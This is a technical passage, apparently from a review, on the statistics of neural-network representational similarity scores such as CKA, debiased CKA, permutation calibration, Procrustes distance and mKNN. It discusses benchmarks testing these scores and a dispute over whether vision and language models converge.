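The chance level of linear CKA depends on the participation ratio, which can be far below the layer's width. The layer in the earlier example, with one dominant component and 500 weak ones, has a participation ratio of about 4, so its chance level with 1,024 inputs is only 0.004. Whitening the layer raises the chance level to 0.49. Any preprocessing that evens out the variances also raises it, so a rise in raw CKA after such a step isn't evidence of a closer match.

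Pure noise is the worst case because it spreads its variance over every available direction. For two layers that each have d independent noise features, compared on n inputs, the chance level is about d/(n + d). This is 0.5 when there are as many features as inputs and 0.89 when there are eight times as many. Murphy and colleagues compared a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix of random numbers with other random matrices that had 1,024 rows and between 10 and 250,000 columns. By the approximation they quote for this case, linear CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range, although the matrices are unrelated.

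Related representations suffer too. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two layers share a fixed amount of signal in every feature, adding more such features at a fixed n pushes linear CKA to 1, whatever its true value. With many features, any two inputs are almost perpendicular, so both Gram matrices approach the same multiple of the identity before centring. In their model the expected score is roughly

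(n × true CKA + d) / (n + d).

With as many features as inputs, a true value of 0.25 therefore comes out as about 0.63.

### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 24 layers each give 576 pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 576 would be about 3 standard deviations above their mean. Gröger and colleagues show, without assuming independence, that the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds the mean by at most a constant times σ√(log M), where σ measures how much the scores fluctuate. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the highest score is probably inflated less in real models than it would be if the scores were independent.

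For mKNN this effect is small in absolute terms. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, a chance score fluctuates by roughly 0.001 if the inputs behave independently, so a search over 576 layer pairs might raise it from 0.010 to 0.013. The problem is bigger for linear CKA, because its chance level differs between layers. If most layers have a participation ratio of 50 but one layer in each model has 300, the maximum score between unrelated models will be near 0.29, which is the chance level for that pair of layers.

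### Debiased CKA

The sum in the numerator of CKA includes the products K_iiL_ii, which compare each input with itself. These are positive for any pairing of the inputs, and they are the source of the chance level. Debiased CKA leaves them out:

1. Compute the Gram matrices of X and Y and set their diagonals to zero.
2. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, both divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Keep the diagonal at zero.
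3. Take the cosine of the angle between the two resulting matrices, as in ordinary CKA.

Debiased CKA can be negative. It is −0.32 for Pair A and 0.9998 for Pair B. Shi and colleagues prove that its average over all shuffles is zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n inputs, as long as the corrected self-similarities in the denominator are positive. For 1,024 inputs the standard deviation is 0.0014, so even a debiased CKA of 0.01 is well outside the range expected by chance.

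In the random-matrix test, debiased CKA stayed at zero for every width. Murphy and colleagues also compared two image classifiers with brain scans of three people who had looked at 720 of the same images. They computed the scores with the correct pairing and again after shuffling the brain data. Shuffling lowered ordinary CKA only slightly. Debiased CKA was zero after shuffling and slightly positive with the correct pairing, with the highest values between early visual areas and early network layers, a pattern neuroscientists already knew. In a comparison using magnetic recordings of brain activity, with different participants and more images, shuffling did not lower ordinary CKA, and debiased CKA showed no relationship.

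According to the chance-level formula, the ordinary CKA score for shuffled data depends only on the two participation ratios and the number of inputs. Brain data have a lower participation ratio than random numbers of the same width, which can explain why Murphy and colleagues got different scores for shuffled brain data and random numbers. This explanation is simpler than their suggestion that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure shared by all brain responses.

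### Permutation calibration

Debiasing needs a separate derivation for each score. Gröger and colleagues instead estimate the chance distribution by shuffling, which works for any score. For a single pair of layers:

1. Compute the score s with the correct pairing.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and recompute the score. Do this at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including s, from lowest to highest. The threshold τ is the one 95% of the way up, which with 200 shuffles is the 191st of 201.
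4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.
5. Also report a p-value: one plus the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s, divided by one plus the number of shuffles.

If the two representations are unrelated, the correct pairing is statistically no different from a random one, so s exceeds τ at most 5% of the time. This holds for any distribution of activations.

Dividing by 1 − τ matters as much as subtracting τ. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw score is 0.625 and the chance level is 0.5. Subtracting alone gives 0.125, while (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) recovers 0.25. For mean squared CCA, using the exact chance level in place of τ turns the formula into adjusted R², which corrects a regression for its number of predictors. The rescaling is not exact in general, and the calibrated score is slightly conservative because τ is above the average shuffled score.

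For the maximum over layers, the shuffles have to repeat the whole search:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and take the maximum.
2. Draw one shuffle of the inputs and apply it to every layer of the second model. Recompute all the scores and take the maximum again.
3. After at least 200 shuffles, find the threshold, the calibrated score and the p-value from these maxima, as before.

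Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because the maximum still favours pairs that scored high by chance. Shuffling takes little compute for linear CKA and mKNN, since it only relabels Gram matrices or neighbour lists that have already been computed. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA and 52 for mKNN.

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on unrelated artificial representations with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 features, drawn from a normal distribution and from two distributions with more extreme values. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of width to inputs, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero, with a false positive rate of at most 5%. When they added a shared signal, the detection rate rose quickly with the signal's strength. Calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA. In a separate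 test, they gave two artificial models between 2 and 128 unrelated layers each, with eight features per input. Only the raw maximum rose with the number of layers, not the calibrated one. The layers were independent of one another, which makes the effect of searching across layers larger than in a real network.

Shi and colleagues point out that the layer pair with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for the calibrated maximum, even when another pair has the highest score. This can change how models rank. Suppose the best pair scores 0.30 in a small model and 0.35 in a large one, both with a chance level of 0.10, but the large model also has a high-dimensional layer whose chance level is 0.25. The calibrated maximum is about 0.22 for the small model and 0.13 for the large one. The p-values are still valid, but the large model now ranks below the small one because of a layer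 that isn't part of its best pair. This problem has already complicated one dispute about whether vision and language models converge. Debiased CKA avoids it because its chance level is zero at every layer, although a search over its scores still needs calibration.

Shuffling is also valid only if the inputs are interchangeable. If they include ten frames from each of a hundred videos, a full shuffle breaks up the videos as well as the pairing, and the threshold can be too low. Keeping the groups together, for example by moving whole videos, avoids this.

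### Centered Kernel Distance

Debiased CKA averages zero for shuffled inputs, but it is still biased when the representations are related, because a ratio of two unbiased estimates isn't itself unbiased. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They recommend neither abandoning CKA nor replacing it, but they analyse a related quantity that is easier to estimate. It drops the normalisation and measures the distance between the two centred Gram matrices:

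CKD² = ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩.

Here each Gram matrix is first divided by its number of neurons, and ⟨K, L⟩ is the average of K_ijL_ij over pairs of inputs. The unbiased estimate has three parts:

1. Estimate ⟨K, L⟩ with the correction from debiased CKA, which leaves out comparisons of an input with itself.
2. Estimate ⟨K, K⟩ and ⟨L, L⟩ with the same correction, and also leave out every product of a neuron with itself.
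3. Combine the three estimates as in the formula above.

The second correction matters if the neurons are a sample from a larger population. Multiplying a neuron's contribution by itself always gives a positive result, just as comparing an input with itself does.

Xiong and colleagues prove that the variance of this estimate is at most a constant times

CKD² × ε + ε², with ε = 1/n + 1/N_X + 1/N_Y,

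where N_X and N_Y are the numbers of sampled neurons. The rate doesn't depend on the dimension of the inputs, so photographs don't require exponentially more data than simple patterns. It does mean that a shortage of neurons can't be made up with more inputs. With 100 neurons on each side, going from 1,000 inputs to a million only reduces ε from 0.021 to 0.020. They advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons roughly equal, and their experiments with image classifiers and recordings from two monkeys support this.

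However, CKD depends on the units of the activations. The formula gives a CKD² of 32 for Pair A and 0.5 for Pair B. Multiplying all the activations in Pair B by 10 raises CKD² to 5,000, while linear CKA stays the same. CKD also has no fixed value for unrelated representations. Their ⟨K, L⟩ is zero, so CKD² equals ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩, and a distance means little unless we know that sum.

### Measuring only some of the neurons

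Too few inputs make scores too high, but too few neurons make them too low. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since researchers can read every neuron of an artificial network. Kang and colleagues treat each recorded neuron as a random mixture of the full population. The numerator of CKA is then right on average, but the size of the sampled Gram matrix is too large. Comparing a full representation with N such neurons from the same representation gives a linear CKA of about

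1 / √(1 + (PR + 1)/N),

where the true value is 1. With a participation ratio of 100, the score is 0.71 for 100 neurons and 0.41 for 20.

CCA scores also fall, because the principal directions of a small sample differ from those of the population. The difference is largest for the weaker directions, which can reverse the ranking of two models. In one simulation, Kang and colleagues compared two models with an artificial brain. The first model matched the brain's three strongest directions, and the second matched the next three more closely. The second had the higher SVCCA score with the full population, but the first scored higher when they sampled only 30 neurons for 200 inputs.

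Their correction fits a power law to the variances, calculates how far sampling should have moved each direction, and then finds the population overlaps that best explain the measured ones. In simulations where the true similarity was 1, it gave values close to 1 with only about 20 neurons. With 20 of 103 neurons from a monkey's visual cortex, it raised the similarity to every model and changed how some of them ranked. The simulations are stronger evidence because nobody knows the true similarity for the monkey. The method can recover only the strongest directions, and it relies on the power law being roughly right.

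Neither this correction nor CKD helps if the recorded neurons aren't a random sample. Yamins and Nayebi note that concentrating electrodes in one area affects linear CKA in much the same way as copying some features.

### Noise in the activations and in the training data

Independent noise also lowers the scores. If every feature has variance 1 and we add noise of variance 1 to one of two identical representations, both linear CKA and CCA fall from 1 to 0.5, given plenty of inputs. If there are instead two features with variances of 100 and 1, the same noise lowers linear CKA only to 0.99 but lowers CCA to 0.75, because the noise is as large as the weaker feature and CCA gives both features equal weight.

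With limited inputs, noise pushes raw CKA towards its chance level instead of zero. If the noise in Y is large and spread over very many dimensions, every input is about equally far from every other, and linear CKA approaches √(PR_X/(n − 1)), which is also the chance level for that pair. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a related method from neuroscience, compares tables of distances. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives the limit of RSA without centring under the same kind of noise as the mean squared distance in X divided by the root mean square of those squared distances. This ratio doesn't have to fall as n grows, although the paper concludes that it falls in proportion to 1/n. Without centring, two unrelated tables of distances can look very similar just because all distances are positive.

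Xiong and colleagues show that their estimate of CKD² is unbiased with a single measurement per input if the noise is independent across neurons, because such noise only causes bias through products of a neuron with itself. If the noise is correlated across neurons, as it often is in the brain, an unbiased estimate requires two measurements per input, and two are enough.

Noise in the training data changes what the networks learn. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on separate noisy datasets and measured how well close neighbours in one representation predicted neighbours in the other. Agreement always rose as noise fell, but it did not always rise with more data. For two-layer linear networks with equally strong signal and noise, their formula gives a correlation between the two learned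 representations of 0.17 with half as many training examples as input dimensions, 0.09 with 1.1 times as many, and 0.80 with five times as many. The correlation is lowest near the point where the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, which is also where its weights absorb the most noise. Nonlinear networks followed the same pattern. Because the networks in these pairs learned different representations, no correction for chance or measurement noise should make them look alike.

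### What a score above chance leaves open

With enough inputs, even a very weak relationship is statistically significant. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images, and every pair scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN. Most had p-values near 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles, so we can't use those p-values to tell a close match from a faint one.

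Calibrated scores vary with the strength of the match, but subtracting a chance level doesn't put different measures on a common scale. Because mKNN measures shared neighbours and linear CKA measures shared variance, a calibrated score of 0.2 on one isn't equivalent to 0.2 on the other.

Shuffling also destroys every kind of relationship, so a score above chance could come from something trivial. If a vision model's activations vary with the amount of detail in a photograph, and a language model's vary with the length of the caption, the two will score above chance as long as detailed photographs tend to have longer captions. Testing for a more specific relationship requires a narrower shuffle, such as one that only exchanges captions of the same length.

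Calibration also does not remove the weaknesses of the score itself. In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, one shared outlier was enough to give a linear CKA of 0.94. A shuffle almost never pairs the outlier with itself, so the chance level is only about 0.01 and the calibrated score is still about 0.94.

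## Whether the scores track what networks do

Nobody knows the true similarity of two trained networks, so researchers have to test the scores indirectly. They can build cases where the design determines the answer, as in the layer-matching test, which assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar. They can also measure how differently the networks behave and check whether lower scores go with larger differences.

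Both kinds of test can mislead. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReSi* that networks may not learn what the designer intended, and that a difference in behaviour may come from the final classifier instead of the representation. If two networks give different outputs and the final classifier doesn't explain the difference, their representations must differ at some layer. But two networks with the same outputs can have different representations, as the survey by Klabunde and colleagues notes, so a low similarity score for them isn't necessarily a mistake.

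### Procrustes distance

A fourth score often does well in these tests. Procrustes distance rotates or reflects one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains. Centre X and Y, add columns of zeros to the narrower one, and scale each so that its squared entries add up to 1. The squared distance is then

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = 2 − 2P,

where the minimum is over all orthogonal matrices Q, and P is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. (Expanding the square leaves 2 − 2 tr(QᵀYᵀX), and P is the largest value that trace can take.) Because of the scaling step, Procrustes distance is invariant to the same transformations as linear CKA.

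The numerator of linear CKA sums the squares of those singular values, so the large ones count for more than they do in P. If X and Y contain the same patterns over the inputs at different strengths, P weights each pattern by the product of its standard deviations in X and Y, while linear CKA weights it by the product of its variances. P is 0.6 for Pair A and 0.99 for Pair B. Linear CKA ranks the pairs the same way but with a wider gap, at 0.22 for Pair A and 0.9999 for Pair B.

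### Deleting components and changing the random seed

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt required a score to change when a representation loses something that matters (sensitivity) and to change little when nothing important differs (specificity). They compared linear CKA, Procrustes distance and PWCCA, and found that PWCCA did far better than plain CCA. They didn't test a neighbour score.

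The specificity test compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. According to PWCCA, the seventh layers of two models were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own model. Linear CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer together than layers three apart in the same model. With Procrustes distance, the layers in the same model had to be four or five apart before the two seventh layers were closer.

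To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of a BERT layer, weakest first, until its distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two training runs. As they deleted components, they measured how accurately a linear probe classified film reviews as positive or negative. With the complete last layer, the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

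| Score | Components deleted before the change exceeds the threshold | Probe accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

Linear CKA comes last because its formula gives little weight to low-variance components. If some components of a representation are deleted, linear CKA between the original and the reduced version is the square root of the surviving share of Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of component i. P is the square root of the surviving share of Σλᵢ. Suppose the variances of 768 components fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Deleting 97% of the components, all but the top 23, leaves linear CKA at 0.99 but lowers P to 0.72.

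Ding and colleagues then turned these checks into a benchmark. They collected many representations, took the best-performing one as the reference, and calculated the rank correlation, across representations, between distance from the reference and shortfall in performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the representations by distance gives the same order as ranking them by shortfall.

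| What varies | Performance measure | Procrustes | Linear CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT seed and layer | Probe, question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT seed and layer | Probe, film reviews | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT seed and deleted components | Probe, film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
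| Pretraining and fine-tuning seed | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Image classifier seed and layer | Probe, 100 kinds of object | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| Image classifier seed and layer | Probe, house numbers | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| Image classifier seed | Corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

Dashes mark cases with fewer images than features, where PWCCA can't be computed. Linear CKA does best when depth varies, and PWCCA does best when components are missing. Procrustes distance is always close to the best, but its average over the language tests is only slightly higher than the other two (0.58, against 0.56 for linear CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA). The high correlations in the first two rows are the easiest to achieve, because probe accuracy depends strongly on depth and any distance that grows steadily with depth will do well.

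In the fourth row, the 100 fine-tuned models performed alike on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Surprisingly, the distances predicted some of this variation, even though Ding and colleagues computed them from ordinary sentences only. So part of the sensitivity to random seeds that counted against PWCCA in the first check reflects real differences between the models. With the other unusual inputs, no score did much better than chance, perhaps because accuracy varied less.

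### Eight scores against the predictions of 19 vision models

Two models with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, so Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared models' individual predictions in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. They took 19 vision models, including some untrained ones, and trained a linear classifier on each model's activations, mostly from the penultimate layer. They then used nine measures of agreement between each pair of models, such as how often both were right about the same image and whether they confused the same classes. The 20 datasets included sketches, silhouettes, distorted photographs, flowers and faces.

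The nine behavioural measures largely agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.85. The eight representational scores agreed less, at 0.58. The next table shows how well some of those scores matched the average behavioural similarity and separated trained models from untrained ones. The last column gives this separation as the difference, in standard deviations, between the average score for two trained models and the average for a trained and an untrained model.

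| Score | Correlation with behaviour | Separation of trained from untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 0.70 | 3.73 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 | – |
| RSA | 0.53 | – |
| Linear regression between activations | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| CCA | 0.22 | 0.57 |

Bo and colleagues single out the first three, which all depend on the overall arrangement of the inputs. They also tested mKNN but did not single it out.

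Including untrained models may have favoured these scores. Untrained models behave very differently from trained ones, so a score can get a high correlation just by separating the two groups, without ranking the trained models correctly. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions. CCA may also have had too few images. Seventeen of the datasets have between 160 and 1,280 images, while the penultimate layer of VGG16, one of the models, has 4,096 features. With so many more features than images, CCA is close to 1 whatever the models have learned. The 0.22 is therefore a reason for caution when using CCA on small datasets, but weak evidence that ignoring linear maps is wrong.

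The result also depends on how the classifier uses the activations. A linear classifier with limited training relies mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, as linear CKA does. Bo and colleagues note that a readout from only a few neurons could give different results.

### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi, published in 2025, is the broadest of these comparisons. It applies 24 scores to 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (networks of linked items, such as papers that cite one another). Two of its six tests compare the scores with behaviour:

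- Networks trained from different seeds should score lower when their accuracies differ more.
- The same networks should score lower when their individual predictions differ more.

The other four fix the answer by design:

- Networks trained on equally randomised labels should resemble each other more than networks trained on more or less randomised ones.
- The same should hold for networks whose training data contained an equally reliable shortcut, an artificial clue that gives away the label.
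- It should also hold for networks trained with the same amount of augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training data.
- Within a network, layers that are further apart should be less similar.

The neighbour score here is Jaccard similarity, which is like mKNN but divides the number of shared neighbours by the size of the union of the two neighbour sets. An input that shares a fraction m of its neighbours has a Jaccard score of m/(2 − m), so Jaccard and mKNN always rank individual inputs in the same order.

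The table below gives results for one language model (BERT on film reviews) and one vision model (an 18-layer ResNet on 100 classes of photographs), in that order. The rows for accuracy, predictions and layer order show rank correlations. The other rows show areas under a precision–recall curve, which equal 1 when every pair from the same group scores higher than every pair from different groups.

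| Test | PWCCA | SVCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.33 / −0.02 | −0.08 / 0.29 | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Predictions | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.47 / 0.21 | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.36 / 0.55 | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
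| Augmentation | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.40 | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.64 / 0.20 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

Of the five scores, Jaccard best matches individual predictions in both models. But it is poor at separating BERT networks by how random their labels were, and it orders the ResNet's layers much less accurately than linear CKA does. PWCCA orders BERT's layers perfectly but fails almost completely on the ResNet's, and its correlations with BERT's behaviour have the wrong sign.

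Combining all the tests, datasets and architectures gives these places out of 24, by median rank:

| Score | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Procrustes | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Jaccard | 7 | 12 | 1 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |

No score ranks first every time. Procrustes distance is always in the top half but never first. Distance correlation, which few people use for networks, is the most consistent of the 24 scores. It works like linear CKA but starts from distances instead of inner products, and it came third on graphs and second on both language and vision.

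Preprocessing mattered here too. ReSi includes Procrustes distance with and without the step that scales both representations to the same size. For one graph network, the correlation with differences in predictions was 0.63 with scaling and −0.18 without it. For BERT with random labels, leaving out the scaling improved the result from 0.49 to 0.86.

Jaccard did well in vision, but mKNN didn't stand out in Bo and colleagues' results, possibly because the studies compared different sets of networks. ReSi's behavioural tests use networks that differ only in their training seed, while Bo and colleagues mixed architectures and included untrained models. Scores based on neighbours may be better at detecting small differences, and scores based on overall geometry better at detecting large ones, but neither study tests this directly.

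ReSi also assumes that two networks that have memorised random labels resemble each other, which need not be true. Its tests of accuracy and predictions use only ten networks per dataset, and every test except the layer-order test uses representations from the last hidden layer. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully control what a network learns.

### Same function, different representations

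These benchmarks rate a score by how well it tracks behaviour. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) work out how much representations can vary while behaviour stays the same. They study networks with two linear layers, where the hidden representation of an input x is W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x.

The readout W₂ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need, provided the readout ignores it or cancels it out. So two networks with the same outputs need not have linearly related representations.

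Suppose the inputs vary along a, b and c, and the task is to output a. One network could have the hidden layer [a, 10b] and another [a, 10c], with readouts that use only the first neuron. Their outputs are identical, but linear CKA is 0.0001, CCA is 0.5 and mKNN is 0 at k = 1. Conversely, if two networks share the hidden layer [a, 10b], but one outputs a and the other outputs b, every score is 1 even though the outputs are uncorrelated.

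Braun and colleagues prove that all the weights that solve the task with the smallest ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² have the same Gram matrix, so their representations differ only by an orthogonal transformation. The same is true of the weights that solve it with the smallest ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X here has one input per column, so W₁X holds the hidden activations. But the two Gram matrices are different unless the inputs are white, so a solution of the first kind can score below 1 when compared with one of the second.

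Robustness to noise in the weights pushes a network towards these solutions. Noise in W₂ multiplies the hidden activations, and noise in W₁ passes through W₂, so with suitably scaled noise the expected error grows with ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖². Good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs don't favour these solutions, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁.

In simulations, Braun and colleagues let the weights drift randomly without changing the output on the training data. RSA scores between low-norm solutions stayed fixed, but scores between unconstrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The accuracy of a linear regression from one representation to the other depended mainly on the type of solution, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

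They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until the table of activations for 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image.

These results show which solutions exist, but not which ones training finds. After ordinary training from small weights, the ReLU network's representation reflected the digit classes, and producing the elephants took a separate optimisation. But representations can also differ without that extra step. Nielsen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that had almost the same test loss but arranged the classes differently.

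### Similar representations, different predictions

Adversarial attacks are small changes to an image that make a classifier fail. Relying mostly on linear CKA, Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks trained to resist these attacks have very similar representations whatever their architecture. They concluded that studying one such network could stand in for studying them all.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) checked this with linear CKA, Procrustes, Jaccard and a score that compares topology. On the full ImageNet dataset, all four scores rose as the networks became more robust, so the finding wasn't peculiar to linear CKA, but the networks' predictions agreed less often. Similarity didn't rise reliably on CIFAR-10 or on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where only Jaccard had a significant correlation with robustness.

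Two networks' representations could differ only on the images where their predictions differ, and an average over all images could hide this. Klabunde and colleagues therefore scored the images where two networks agreed separately from those where they disagreed. According to linear CKA, Procrustes and the topological score, representations were more similar on the images where the networks disagreed. Only Jaccard was lower on those images, typically by less than one neighbour out of ten.

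They then discarded each robust network's final classifier and trained a new linear one on the frozen activations. The new classifiers agreed with one another more often than the original ones had, except where one of the pair was a poorly performing 18-layer network. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the classifiers rather than the representations. The new classifiers agreed more despite being less accurate than the originals, which also weakens another explanation, that robust networks disagree because they are less accurate and so have more ways to be wrong.

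Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the representations become similar only late in training, which leaves the classifiers too little time to converge, but they didn't test this directly. Whatever the cause, the scores weren't wrong for the layer they measured, but they don't show that the whole networks behave alike.

Similar representations don't guarantee that two models will learn alike either. When a model trains on an example, the change to its output layer is proportional to the activations multiplied by the error, and the error depends on the label. *The Geometry of Updates* proves that two tasks can produce identical activations but perpendicular updates to the output layer. In one experiment, the tasks used the same prompts and differed only in the words that served as labels. A score based on activations picked the best source task for transfer 20% of the time, no better than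 chance. A score that also used the errors picked it 66.7% of the time.

### Matched scores, different neurons

Two networks can match in both their scores and their accuracy while their individual neurons respond to inputs differently. Bertram and colleagues showed this in 2026 with small convolutional networks that recognise handwritten digits. They trained 20 networks normally and 20 with an extra objective that made neurons respond alike if they responded most strongly to the same digit. Neurons trained with the extra objective specialised in single digits, while those in the normally trained networks responded to several.

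To measure this organisation, they treated each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to the images, and compared the distances between neurons in one network with those in another. The table compares both groups with normally trained networks.

| Measure | Normal networks | Networks with specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes (as variance explained) | 0.950 | 0.941 |
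| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows is statistically significant. But the specialised networks used more separate sets of neurons for each digit, and neurons for the same digit were more strongly connected to one another.

The unchanged scores are expected from measures that ignore rotation, because rotating the features can turn neurons that each respond to one thing into neurons that each respond to a mixture. The experiment adds evidence that training can produce such a difference with almost no loss of accuracy.

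The evidence that it affects behaviour is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the specialised networks averaged 28.2% accuracy against 31.8% for the other group, a barely significant gap, and no single level of heavy blur gave a significant difference. The specialised networks were also slightly worse on clean digits (98.3% against 98.6%), so the two groups weren't perfectly matched. With a much stronger version of the extra objective, linear CKA did fall, to 0.936. Bertram and colleagues add that the objective changed both the connections and the sharpness of the responses, so they can't tell which change caused which effect.

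Nobody designed these scores to show that two networks work the same way inside. They compare what a later layer could read from the activations, and they ignore rotation by design. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge these limits and offer their measure of neuron organisation to supplement the scores.

The reply is a sound defence of the scores, but it doesn't justify the conclusions researchers draw from them. Bo and colleagues describe several influential studies that compared networks with the brain and took a good match as evidence that the two serve the same computational goal. A similarity score alone doesn't support that inference, because the same score is compatible with different neurons, readouts and functions.

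The reply also doesn't cover every failure. When a probe's accuracy drops from 80% to 63% while linear CKA barely changes, the representation has lost information that a later layer could have used.

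## A worked dispute: do vision and language models converge?

Between May 2024 and October 2026, five studies tested whether vision models and language models represent the world more similarly as they improve. They used many of the same models and the same 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, yet each reached a different conclusion. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of score, the number of images, and how each study handled layers and chance similarity.

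### The claim and its first evidence

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions correspond to the shadows. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, because larger networks are better at finding the best representation, and because deep networks tend towards simple solutions.

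They also worked out an idealised case. Suppose the world is a series of events, and an image and a caption each record an event without losing anything. A contrastive learner sees two observations and learns to judge whether they occurred close together in time. Under mild conditions, the best such learner has inner products

⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = log( P(x, x′) / (P(x)P(x′)) ) + constant,

where P(x, x′) is the probability of seeing x and x′ close together. These probabilities belong to the events, so they are the same whether we record the events as images or as text. The two learners therefore have the same inner products up to a constant, and the constant cancels from every distance. Linear CKA between them would be 1, and so would mKNN at every k.

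Real captions leave out most of what is in an image, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for lossless observations. Their experiments also test much less than the argument implies, because mKNN uses distances only to find the neighbours.

The experiments compared vision transformers with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, using k = 10 and the best-matching pair of layers. The mKNN score rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text, and better vision models also scored higher. Language models that scored higher against DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, did better on tests of commonsense reasoning and school mathematics. CKNNA, a hybrid of CKA and mKNN, is the same as ordinary CKA at k = 1,024, and the trend became clearer as k fell from that value.

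The highest mKNN score was only 0.16, against a chance level of about 0.01. At that score, an image and its caption shared fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between this score and a perfect 1 is noise or a real difference. Short captions may explain some of it. When the researchers had a language model summarise detailed captions to various lengths, the longer summaries gave higher scores.

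### Calibration removes one trend and keeps another

Larger models tend to have wider layers and more of them, and both can raise a score by chance. In February 2026, Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with calibrated scores. They paired each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, giving 204 pairs. Layer widths ranged from 0.19 to 8 times the number of images. For each pair, they took the highest score over all layers and calibrated it by shuffling the inputs. They then calculated how strongly the scores correlated with the language model's ability.

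| Score | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

The trend in SVCCA also disappeared. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast when they compared video models with language models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while mKNN rose with language ability for the two largest video models.

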